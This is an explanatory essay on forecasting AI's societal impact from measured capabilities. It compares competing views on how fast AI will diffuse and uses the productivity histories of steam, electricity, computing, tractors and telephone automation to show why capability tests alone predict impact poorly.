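# Can the societal impact of AI be forecast from measured capabilities?

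## What capability tests measure and what an impact forecast needs

Forecasting the societal impact of artificial intelligence from measured capabilities means reasoning from what AI models can do in tests to what will change once people use them. AI developers, government institutes and independent evaluators run the tests. Investors, ministries and workers want forecasts of how fast economies will grow, which jobs will shrink and how much damage a malicious user could do. Many steps lie between a test result and a change in society, and people and organisations take most of them at their own pace.

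In 2026 AI's capabilities were unusually far ahead of its measured effect on the economy. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Meanwhile, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the US Federal Reserve, reported only small effects of AI on aggregate productivity growth, the growth in what a whole economy produces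 from a given amount of work.

These findings are compatible. The economists finished most of their analysis in June, five months before the proof, and mathematicians had long assumed that the hypothesis was true, so the lack of a proof wasn't holding back anyone's output. The proof is still very strong evidence of what models can do, and it came earlier than expected. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had put the chance of even one more Millennium problem (a short list of famous open questions that includes this one) being solved by the end of the year at 10%. Even if people had known about this capability in advance, they would still have been far from able to forecast productivity.

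### Terms

A *capability* is something a model can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Claude can prove hard theorems, for example, even if no bank or hospital needs it to. A *capability evaluation* is a structured test of a capability, and a *benchmark* is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a score. The American bar exam is a convenient benchmark, and AI has passed it. But Arvind Narayanan argues in the slides *AI as Normal Technology* that a lawyer's job is not to answer bar exam questions all day.

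*Reliability* is how consistently a system succeeds at a task it is able to do. A model that reads 19 out of 20 invoices correctly has the capability, but a firm using it to pay 10,000 invoices a month would still have about 500 mistakes to find.

*Adoption* is the decision of one person or firm to use a technology, and its depth is how much of their work they use it for. A law firm that buys an AI research tool has adopted it, but the adoption is deeper if its lawyers draft every brief with the tool than if they open it once a week. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through a population. In the United States, the share of employees who use AI at work rose from 20% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025).

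Estimates of AI diffusion depend heavily on whether they count firms or workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note that compares three surveys, reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. TechInformed, a trade publication, gives the other two results, which are that about 41% of workers used generative AI for work and that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. A firm with fifty thousand staff counts once in the first figure and fifty thousand times in the last. The same comparison can therefore be used to argue that diffusion is slow or that it is fast.

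*Impact* is a change in the world outside the test, such as a change in output, jobs, health or harm. For example, the law firm might take on more cases, lower its fees or stop hiring juniors.

The last term, *general-purpose technology*, means a technology that keeps improving, spreads to many sectors and prompts further inventions in them. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI*, contrast the light bulb with the electric dynamo. The light bulb raised productivity growth while people were installing it, but the effect faded once the market was full. The dynamo led to repeated rounds of invention, and growth stayed higher. They see "clear signs" that generative AI is like the dynamo. They also call it an "invention in the method of invention", a technology that makes research itself more efficient. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), by the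 same four economists, uses the more cautious phrase "suggestive evidence". The classification implies that the gains will last, but does not establish how large they will be or when they will arrive.

### From a score to a consequence

The path from a benchmark to a change in society has roughly six stages: a test score, useful work, a product, adoption, reorganisation and an aggregate effect. Law can illustrate these stages.

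Passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can draft a brief that a judge would accept, citing only cases that exist. Even if it can, a company has to turn the model into a product, with access to case databases and some check on invented citations. Firms then have to buy the product, and lawyers have to get used to using it. After that, firms have to reorganise their work. If a draft that took a junior lawyer two days now takes an hour, the firm has to decide what juniors do instead, who reviews all the extra drafts, and what to charge when it has always billed by the hour. The aggregate effect appears only when these changes add up across a country's firms and courts.

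Some of the gain can be lost at any step, including the last. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) lists legal services among the fields where competition is so strong that productivity gains feed an arms race. If both sides of a lawsuit can write twice as many motions, both may do so, and the client is no better off. In Lichtenberg's article *Fed study* (2026), Serdar Ozkan, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes another way gains can disappear. When AI makes some kind of output abundant, the output loses value, and a real gain may never appear in the statistics. Lichtenberg also describes the *bottleneck*, a step that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the whole process. For example, faster drafting does not help two people find a time to meet.

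Effects can also grow along the chain from capability to impact. A general-purpose technology prompts inventions that nobody could have included in a test of its first version. Use also feeds back into development. Narayanan argues that AI now needs to learn by doing, and points to self-driving cars, which took decades to mature. The chain is therefore a simplification, and a forecaster who assumes that effects can only shrink along it will underestimate the impact.

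Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the two computer scientists behind the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), divide the same ground into four stages. Two belong to development and two to diffusion. *Methods* are the underlying techniques and the capabilities that come with them. *Products* are the applications that developers build on those methods. *Early adoption* is the period in which individuals learn to use the products, and *adaptation* covers the changes to organisations, laws and norms that often require many people to act together. Narayanan's slides pair each stage with an example, a kind of measurement and the forces that slow it down:

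| Stage | Example | What measures it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding onto the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare people's work with and without AI | The last stretch from demonstration to finished tool; poor reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; worries about safety |
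| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Benchmarks appear only in the first of the four rows. Each later stage needs its own measurements, so a forecaster who has only benchmark scores must guess at the other three.

Narayanan and Kapoor stress the distinction between the second stage and the third, writing that "deployment is not diffusion". A developer can deploy a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Their example is the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Almost a year after the release, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

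Their central claim, drawn from this framework, is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. If so, individuals, firms and governments can shape the outcome at many points, and the speed of capability development matters less than most commentators assume. They regard this as a weak claim, close to a tautology. For risks it is less trivial than they allow, because some harms need very little deployment. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, use a similar three-stage chain (a capability exists, organisations deploy it, society changes) and warn that a dangerous capability can have consequences before it is widely used. A single attacker does not have to wait for the kind of reorganisation that an economy needs before its productivity rises.

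### Whether, how large and when

A forecast of impact can address whether an effect will occur, how large it will be, and when it will come. People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. For example, someone who sees a model pass a medical exam may conclude that doctors will soon be out of work, although the result is only partial evidence about whether that will happen and doesn't indicate when. Flat productivity figures three years after the launch of ChatGPT lead others to conclude that the technology will never have much effect, when the figures are only evidence that it hasn't had one yet.

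Capability tests bear mainly on the first question. If no system can do a task under any conditions, no firm will automate it, but a system's ability to do a task is much weaker evidence that firms will automate it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe capability thresholds as "necessary but not always sufficient conditions for impact", which their critics can accept.

Some apparent disputes about AI can be resolved by separating forecasts of capability from forecasts of societal impact. Sarma and colleagues imagine a computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030, and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because the computer scientist is predicting when a capability will exist and the economist when it will change society.

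The wording of a question alone can shift a forecast by decades. In a survey of AI researchers that the RAND study discusses, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the "full automation of labor" was 2116. One might expect the two events to arrive fairly close together, so the 69-year gap is a reason to doubt that respondents had a settled view of either date.

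Executives, too, mostly answer the first question when they talk about AI. Lichtenberg reports that economists at the St. Louis Fed examined about 490,000 earnings-call transcripts from American companies and found that about 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity described future gains. That share has held steady since 2023. We would see this pattern early in a slow but real transformation, but also if the gains never arrived.

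The timing of an impact is also hard to forecast because one stalled stage can delay every stage after it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious to everyone involved. Measuring the available replacements would not have predicted this delay.

### How errors compound

For the "how large" question, the length of the chain matters arithmetically. Suppose a forecaster estimates an effect by multiplying five numbers, one for each link between the six points above, and suppose that the true value of each could be half or double the estimate. If all five errors go the same way, the result is wrong by a factor of

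2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32.

If the errors are independent, some will cancel. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and independent errors in a sum combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Each of the five links contributes ln 2, or about 0.69, so the combined error is √5 × 0.69 ≈ 1.55, which corresponds to a factor of e^1.55 ≈ 4.7.

If the errors are independent, a hypothetical forecast that AI will raise national output by 1% has a plausible range of about 0.2% to 4.7%. Statisticians would struggle to detect an effect at the low end, while one at the high end would be very large. If all the errors run in one direction, the range is 0.03% to 32%. If a factor of two is the typical error on each link (one standard deviation, in logarithms), roughly one outcome in three falls outside the narrower range.

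Real errors probably lie between the two cases, since the links share causes. A forecaster who overestimates a model's reliability will tend to overestimate its usefulness, and then the number of firms that keep paying for it. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the factor is about 15.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the benefit of better testing. If a perfect evaluation removed all doubt about the first link, four uncertain links would remain, and with independent errors the factor would fall only from 4.7 to 4. A test that also reduced the doubt about later links, for instance by measuring reliability on real work, would help more.

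An estimate in Narayanan's slides illustrates the problem. About 40% of American adults use generative AI, but they use it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, which would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply a 25% productivity gain during the hours in which people use AI, so the sevenfold spread comes entirely from uncertainty about how much they use it. That uncertainty concerns present use, which surveys can at least try to measure. Any uncertainty about the 25% gain would widen the range further.

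### Two positions

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy profoundly but over decades, as electricity did. They think the limits on its impact are mostly outside the technology, in habits, institutions and law, so better models cannot remove them. They expect slow impact even if capabilities keep improving, and they say in advance that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself.

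The AI Futures Project takes the opposing view. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence follows within a few years. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejects six of their theses, including the claims that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse and that strict "speed limits" govern its progress. On this view, the record of earlier technologies is a poor guide because no steam engine or dynamo could help with its own introduction. Sarma and colleagues also note that sufficiently capable systems might shorten the later stages by helping with their own deployment.

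The two camps would therefore read the November proof differently. Narayanan and Kapoor would count it as progress in the first of four stages. Williams reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for many years, called the proof the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams also leaves open the possibility that the kind of intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis does not carry over far beyond mathematics and coding, and that the same models may still struggle to plan a wedding.

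## How long steam, electricity and computing took to raise productivity

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Economic historians estimate that steam took at least eighty years to make its largest contribution to growth, electricity about forty, and computing between twenty-five and forty-five, depending on which invention is counted as its start. Most of these estimates come from growth accounting, which divides an economy's growth among its sources.

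### Growth accounting

Output can grow because people work more hours, because they have more machines and buildings to work with, or because they get more out of the same hours and machines. Growth accounting puts all three into one equation:

ΔY/Y = (sK × ΔK/K) + (sL × ΔL/L) + ΔA/A

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. Δ means a change over a year, so ΔY/Y is the growth rate of output. The weights sK and sL are the shares of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. The last term is growth in *total factor productivity*, or output per combined unit of labour and capital. Economists can't observe this growth directly, so they subtract the first two terms from output growth and call the remainder productivity growth. The remainder includes the effects of better technology and management, as well as any errors in the other figures.

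In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2004) reports that British output grew by 2.4% a year between 1831 and 1873. Capital, with a weight of 0.4, accounted for 0.90 percentage points of that growth, and labour, with a weight of 0.6, for 0.75. The remaining 0.75 points a year (2.4 − 0.90 − 0.75) were productivity growth.

To isolate one technology, economists split the terms further. They separate steam engines, say, from all other capital, and productivity gains in supplying steam power from gains elsewhere. They usually also work with output per worker (*labour productivity*). The technology's contribution then has two parts:

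(its share of income × growth in its capital per worker) + (its sector's share of output × productivity growth in that sector)

From 1870 to 1910, income from stationary steam engines was about 2.2% of British national income, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. This growth in horsepower therefore added 0.022 × 3.9, or about 0.09 percentage points, to annual productivity growth. Steam power also became cheaper, which added about 0.05 points, for a total of 0.14.

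Between 1760 and 1800, steam horsepower per worker grew by 4.3% a year, but engines earned only 0.1% of national income. Weighted by that share, the increase in horsepower per worker added only 0.004 percentage points a year to productivity growth. A new technology can grow quickly for decades with little effect on overall productivity because it starts so small.

Both parts leave out some gains. If a factory owner buys electric motors and then finds a better way to arrange the machines, the extra output is a *spillover*, a benefit beyond what the owner paid for. It is counted in the remainder with everything else, so economists need separate evidence to credit it to electricity.

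The method also gives a gross figure, meaning it doesn't subtract the return investors would have earned elsewhere if there had been no railways. Robert Fogel, who studied American railways, therefore argued for counting only the productivity part. Crafts counts both parts but reports that his main conclusions about steam would be the same under Fogel's approach.

### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts estimates how much steam then added each year to the growth of British labour productivity, in percentage points:

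| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | negligible | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam's contribution to productivity growth peaked 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent. During the classic decades of the industrial revolution, steam had almost no effect on the national figures. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, cites an estimate by the historian von Tunzelmann that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower without Watt's engine.

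Britain had too few steam engines for their effect on productivity to be larger. In 1800 it had about 35,000 horsepower of steam and 120,000 of water power. Steam did not catch up until 1830, when each supplied 165,000 horsepower and steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. By 1870 steam had passed two million horsepower, but mines and cotton mills used almost half of it, while farms and services other than transport used hardly any.

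Watt's engines also ran at low pressure, which wasted coal. Cornish engineers, who paid high prices for coal, experimented with higher pressures early in the nineteenth century. Lancashire mill owners had cheap coal and needed reliable power, so they had little reason to copy the Cornish engineers until the Lancashire boiler arrived in the early 1840s. After 1850 the new physics of heat explained why high pressure saved fuel, and engineers pursued it much harder. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire mill about £20 a year in 1800 and 1830, £13 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

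Higher pressure mattered even more at sea because steamships carry their own fuel. Early ones needed so much of it that they had little room for cargo. In 1870 the economic limit of a steam voyage was about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s ships could steam profitably from Britain to the Far East.

The closest thing to a benchmark for steam engines was the coal they burned to deliver one horsepower for one hour. Engines before Watt's needed about 30 pounds, Watt's needed 12.5, and the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century needed 5. The two advances cut coal use by almost the same proportion, 58% and 60%, yet steam's yearly contribution to productivity was about forty times larger in 1850–70 than in 1760–1800. An observer with only the coal figures could not have foreseen this difference, because the second advance reached an economy that already had railways, mills and shipyards ready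 to use it.

Crafts's estimates leave out spillovers. He thinks they were negligible before 1850 and possibly important afterwards, when smoother-running engines let manufacturers build larger factories closer together. Including them would probably make the late peak sharper. Even so, steam was never the main source of British growth. Output per worker grew by a little over 1% a year in the middle of the century, so at its peak steam supplied perhaps a third of that growth.

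### Electricity and the factory

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. The economic historian Paul David compared electricity's slow start with the computer's in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) and *Computer And Dynamo* (1991). In 1899, by his figures, electric light had reached only 3% of American homes, and electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery.

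The motors' share then rose to 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929 (Devine, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*). But the productivity gains depended heavily on which of several very different ways manufacturers chose to use the motors. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructs the sequence from the engineering journals of the time.

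A factory of the 1880s had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. Other belts passed through holes in the floors to reach the upper storeys, and fire could spread through these holes. All the shafts and belts turned all day, however few machines were in use. If the engine or a main shaft broke, a whole room or even the whole factory stopped.

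The first manufacturers to electrify replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the rest. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the work on the factory floor had not changed.

In the 1890s some firms moved to *group drive*, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about 5,260 feet of shafting, or roughly 120 feet each. A department could shut down its own machines, or work late without running the rest of the plant. Group drive also gave architects some freedom. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with belts from a central shaft.

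Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. Fuel for power made up only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving was less than 1% of total cost.

The largest gains came with *unit drive*, which gave every machine its own motor. It often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand. But it removed the shafts, so managers could place machines in the order the work passed through them and run overhead cranes where the shafting had been. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, David and Wright (2003) add that factories could now be lighter, single-storey buildings, because the walls no longer had to support the shafting. Materials moved through the factories faster, and managers could alter one department without stopping the others.

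In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports that driving machinery with electric motors often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed the motors even if they had used several times as much power as the old system. The average factory may well have gained less, because these were the successes of keen early adopters and some of the enthusiasm came from firms that sold the equipment. Still, engineers described the effect in print about two decades before it appeared in national statistics.

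### The surge of the 1920s

For about three decades before 1919, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year. David and Wright report that it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, while electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. In the series that Devine uses, manufacturing output rose by 64% over that decade, though hours worked fell by 5% and capital grew by only 8%.

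Productivity growth accelerated across manufacturing, in 13 of 14 major industry groups. The exception, transport equipment, had already grown unusually fast in the previous decade. Such a broad acceleration suggests a common cause rather than a few separate inventions, and electrification is an obvious candidate. Industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from their capital.

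Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, estimates that electricity added 0.56 percentage points a year to American growth over 1899–1929 and 0.98 points a year in the 1920s. About 0.7 of the 0.98 is a spillover, mainly from the redesign of factories. Crafts bases the spillover figure on a statistical comparison of industries by David and Wright, which attributes 2.4 points of yearly productivity growth in manufacturing to unit drive (giving each machine its own electric motor). Manufacturing was about 30% of the economy, and 0.3 × 2.4 is roughly 0.7. Without David and Wright's result, electricity's estimated contribution in the 1920s would fall to about 0.3 points a year, below that of steam at its peak.

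This result implies that unit drive accounts for only half of the 4.8-point rise in manufacturing productivity growth, from 0.5% a year in 1899–1919 to 5.3% in the 1920s. David and Wright call a narrow technological explanation inadequate and give the labour market as a second cause. More than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. War and then legislation stopped the flow, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers hired more carefully, and workers stayed longer in their jobs.

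According to Devine, the business historian Alfred Chandler linked the productivity gains to the maturing of large companies run by salaried managers, who could coordinate the flow of goods better than markets did. In the early 1920s Henry Ford, who by then controlled mines and railways as well as factories, cut the time from ore in the ground to finished car from 14 days to 3.4. Unit drive made it easier to move goods through production this way, so the electrical and managerial explanations overlap, and no one has cleanly separated them.

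Britain and Japan offer a partial test of David and Wright's view that electrification raised productivity in very different economies, and on balance the evidence supports it. Britain electrified later than the United States, but its factories had caught up by the end of the 1930s. British manufacturing productivity growth rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% in 1924–37, and output per unit of capital rose in every branch. In Japan, growth rose from 2.2% a year to 4.3% in the 1920s and then fell back, although an older set of estimates shows slower growth in the 1920s than in the years around them.

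The surge in productivity was far smaller in Britain than in the United States, even though factories in the two countries ended up about equally electrified and real wages jumped in both. David and Wright suggest that this was because American firms had longer experience of paying high wages and could recruit more high-school graduates, who learned new routines quickly. If they are right, even perfect knowledge of the technology and its adoption would not have been enough to predict its effect on output.

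### Computing and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had been buying computers for decades, yet productivity growth had been slow since the early 1970s. Economists called this the Solow paradox.

After 1995 productivity growth picked up. Two American economists, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, traced the sources, and Crafts summarises their estimates for American businesses outside farming. In percentage points a year:

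| Source of growth | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computers, software and telecoms equipment per worker | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Productivity gains in making that equipment | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| More capital of other kinds per worker | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| All other productivity gains | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| **Growth in labour productivity** | **1.36** | **1.54** | **2.43** |

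Labour productivity growth rose by 0.89 percentage points between the second period and the third. The first two rows together rose by 0.92 points, so computing accounts for slightly more than the whole increase. Most of the 0.92 points came from firms buying much more equipment, and the rest came from chip and computer makers getting better at producing it.

Spillovers from reorganised offices and shops should appear in the fourth row, which fell. Crafts's 2001 paper used an earlier version of these estimates, in which productivity growth outside the production of computing equipment more than doubled in the late 1990s, from 0.51 to 1.13 points. Many economists took part of that rise as a sign that firms had learned to use their computers. The rise disappeared in the later version. Some spillovers may still exist, because studies of individual firms found delayed gains from reorganisation,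 but the national figures were still too unstable to settle the question several years later.

Crafts had a different answer to Solow. Computing added about 0.7 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam did in any period and more than electricity's average for 1899–1929. By the table's figures, that was half of all labour productivity growth in those years. Crafts argued that the real puzzle was why economists had expected more sooner. New equipment makes up little of the economy at first, so its early effect on growth is bound to be small. He conceded that the paradox was valid in one respect, because computing appeared to lack spillovers like those of the 1920s.

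This reply depends on growth accounting's assumption that every kind of capital earns a normal return. Suppose a bank buys computers that turn out to be useless. The accounts still record a contribution from computer capital, and the waste appears as lower productivity growth in the fourth row. Growth accounting therefore cannot rule out that many firms wasted their money on computers in the 1980s, though it can show that even well-spent money would not have produced a boom by 1987.

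The comparison with earlier technologies also somewhat overstates computing's contribution. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so a machine that is twice as fast at the same price counts as more capital. No such adjustment exists for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds a little less than 0.1 points to each of the two parts of computing's contribution. Without it, computing's contribution before 1995 would be well above steam's and about the same as early electricity's.

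### Doubts about the general-purpose label

Economists classify steam, electricity and computing as general-purpose technologies, but some of the historians who study them are uneasy about the term. David and Wright note that the list of candidates has grown to include lasers, the internet, the factory system, mass production and chemical engineering. They worry that "History may not have been long enough" for so many separate revolutions. Some of these may be parts of a larger change, and some productivity surges may come from several technologies combining at the right time. David and Wright still apply the term to the dynamo, but they insist that its effect depended on the conditions of the 1920s.

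Crafts tested theorists' prediction that, if such technologies drive growth, growth should slow when one is exhausted and the next is not yet ready. Some economists had attributed a supposed British slowdown in the late nineteenth century to such a gap between steam and electricity. But steam's contribution fell only from 0.41 to 0.31 points after 1870, and factories were still adding steam power quickly. Crafts also doubts that productivity growth in the whole economy slowed much.

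Historians labelled steam, electricity and computing transformative after they had succeeded, so the comparison leaves out inventions that looked just as promising at the same age and then faded. Forecasters can therefore use the historical delays to estimate how long a transformative technology takes to raise productivity, but not how likely a new technology is to be transformative.

### The three delays compared

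For steam and electricity, horsepower provides a common unit in which to measure the new technology against the old. Computing has no equivalent.

| Technology | Starting point | Half of the relevant power | Largest measured contribution to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1769, Watt's patent | Just after 1830 | 0.41 points, 1850–70 |
| Electricity, United States | 1882, Edison sells power | Shortly before 1919 | 0.98 points, 1919–29 |
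| Computing, United States | About 1970, memory chip and microprocessor | No common unit | 1.79 points, 1996–2001 |

The computing estimates end in 2001, during or just after an economic boom. Part of the last figure may therefore reflect the business cycle, and the peak may have come after 2001.

In his 2002 paper Crafts concluded that the delay before a significant gain in productivity had shortened with each technology. The dates in the table seem to support this, with delays of at least 80 years for steam, about 40 for electricity and about 25 for computing. The drop from steam to electricity is well supported, and would be larger if steam's delay were counted from the engines that drained British mines before Watt. The drop from electricity to computing is much less certain, because it depends on counting from 1970. Businesses and government offices began buying electronic computers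 in the early 1950s, and counting from then makes the delay about 45 years, slightly longer than electricity's.

Anyone who applies these delays to AI must also choose a starting date. With electricity's delay of 40 years, the largest effect on growth would come around 2062 counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, or around 2052 counting from the advances in neural networks of 2012. With computing's delay of 25 years, the dates would be 2047 and 2037.

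## Why the delays were so long

Some inventions spread quickly. Hybrid corn, a cross between genetically different plants that can yield more than either parent, went from 10% to 90% adoption in American farming areas in four to twelve years. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) compares this with a study of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years to make the same rise, and with steam locomotives, which took 54 years.

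Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, give hybrid corn as an example of a technology that spread fast because farmers could adopt it without dramatically changing their practices.

Serious research on hybrid corn began in the first years of the twentieth century, but growers first used the results on a large commercial scale in the early 1930s, according to *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960). Some regions waited even longer. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, compared states and crop districts and attributed the late starts to lags in developing hybrids that suited each area and then in seed producers' decisions to sell there.

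### Better tractors, cheap labour and the value of waiting

American farmers took about half a century to replace their horses with tractors. They had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960. Many economists thought this was too slow. The economic historian Sally Clarke estimated that for every corn belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but hadn't.

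Manuelli and Seshadri disagree, arguing that early tractors were much worse than later ones and, more importantly, that horses remained competitive until farm wages rose. They estimated quality from the prices and characteristics of almost every tractor model sold between 1919 and 1955. The average price, adjusted for inflation, showed little trend after 1920, but quality more than doubled. They then built an economic model in which farmers rent the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, land and labour, unhindered by ignorance, habit or a shortage of credit. Given the actual prices and wages, the model roughly reproduces the number of tractors on American farms from 1910 to 1960. If tractor quality is held at its 1910 level, the model predicts far too few.

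The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's parameters to match the data for 1910 and 1960 and estimated others from the years in between. They also used five-year averages of prices and wages, which they admit partly make up for leaving out the costs of adjustment. Still, the model shows that adoption can be slow without anyone being foolish.

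Old equipment can also remain worth using after something better comes along. Suppose a mill's old machinery costs $10,000 a year to run. New machinery would cost $12,000 a year, with $7,000 for running it and $5,000 for interest and depreciation. The owner should keep the old machinery, because its purchase price is already spent. Once it wears out, replacing it with the same kind would add $4,000 a year, for a total of $14,000, so the owner should switch. David and Wright attribute much of the slow electrification of American factories before the 1920s to this cause, since replacing serviceable factories built for steam and water power wasn't profitable.

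Labour was the running cost that mattered most on farms, since horses needed more of it than tractors did. Farm wages were flat from 1910 to about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled in the 1940s. When Manuelli and Seshadri hold wages at their 1910 level, their model predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. Holding the price of horses constant makes hardly any difference. So a forecaster with perfect information about tractors would still have needed to forecast wages, which depended on events such as the Depression and the Second World War.

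Buyers may also delay because they expect a better model. If fuel and repairs are left out, the yearly cost of owning a machine in Manuelli and Seshadri's model is

cost = P × [1 − (1 − d) / ((1 + r)(1 + g))]

where P is the price, d is the share of the machine that wears out each year, r is the interest rate and g is the yearly improvement in the quality that a dollar buys. Take a $1,000 tractor with 10% wear and 5% interest. If new tractors aren't improving, it costs about $143 a year to own. If they improve by 5% a year, it costs about $184, because next year's better tractors reduce the resale value of this one. Rapid progress therefore gives people a reason to buy later, even while it makes the product more attractive.

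### Ninety years of telephone switching

In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a machine that could connect telephone calls without an operator. AT&T, which came to run most of the American telephone network, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978. The company had plenty of capital and made its own equipment. It also had a strong incentive to automate, since operators made up more than half of its workforce by the 1920s.

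Feigenbaum and Gross divide these ninety years into an initial delay of thirty years and a long tail of sixty. For much of the initial delay, the machines weren't good enough. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it saved little money and gave no better service than operators. The company tested such systems almost continuously from 1907, but they took about another decade to match operators on speed and error rates.

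The rest of the business was an obstacle too, because AT&T had designed it around operators. Operators timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing and helped callers who didn't know how to reach someone. In large cities a telephone number was an exchange name and four digits, so AT&T had to put letters on the dial. It also needed new handsets, directories and accounting methods, and sometimes new buildings. Regulators had to approve any change in prices. The company used newspapers, radio and short films at the cinema to teach customers to dial, and some customers resented having to do the work themselves.

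Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why these connections matter. Each activity in the firm involves a task of its own, such as billing, and a task that all activities share, in this case call switching. Suppose that an activity costs 1.00 before any savings, that automating either task saves 0.15, and that using the same method for both tasks, manual or automatic, saves 0.20. The costs are then:

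- both tasks manual: 1.00 − 0.20 = 0.80
- only switching automated: 1.00 − 0.15 = 0.85
- both tasks automated: 1.00 − 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.50

With these made-up numbers, a firm that installs the switch and changes nothing else sees its running costs rise. If it changes everything, they fall by more than a third, but it has to pay for all the new equipment at once.

AT&T's payroll gives some evidence that the reorganisation happened. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly half after the change to dial, while the companies took on more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers. When advising on larger cities, AT&T's engineers had predicted that automation would cut the need for operators by 70 to 80%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, but one reason for the smaller fall is that people still needed operators for long-distance, information and emergency calls.

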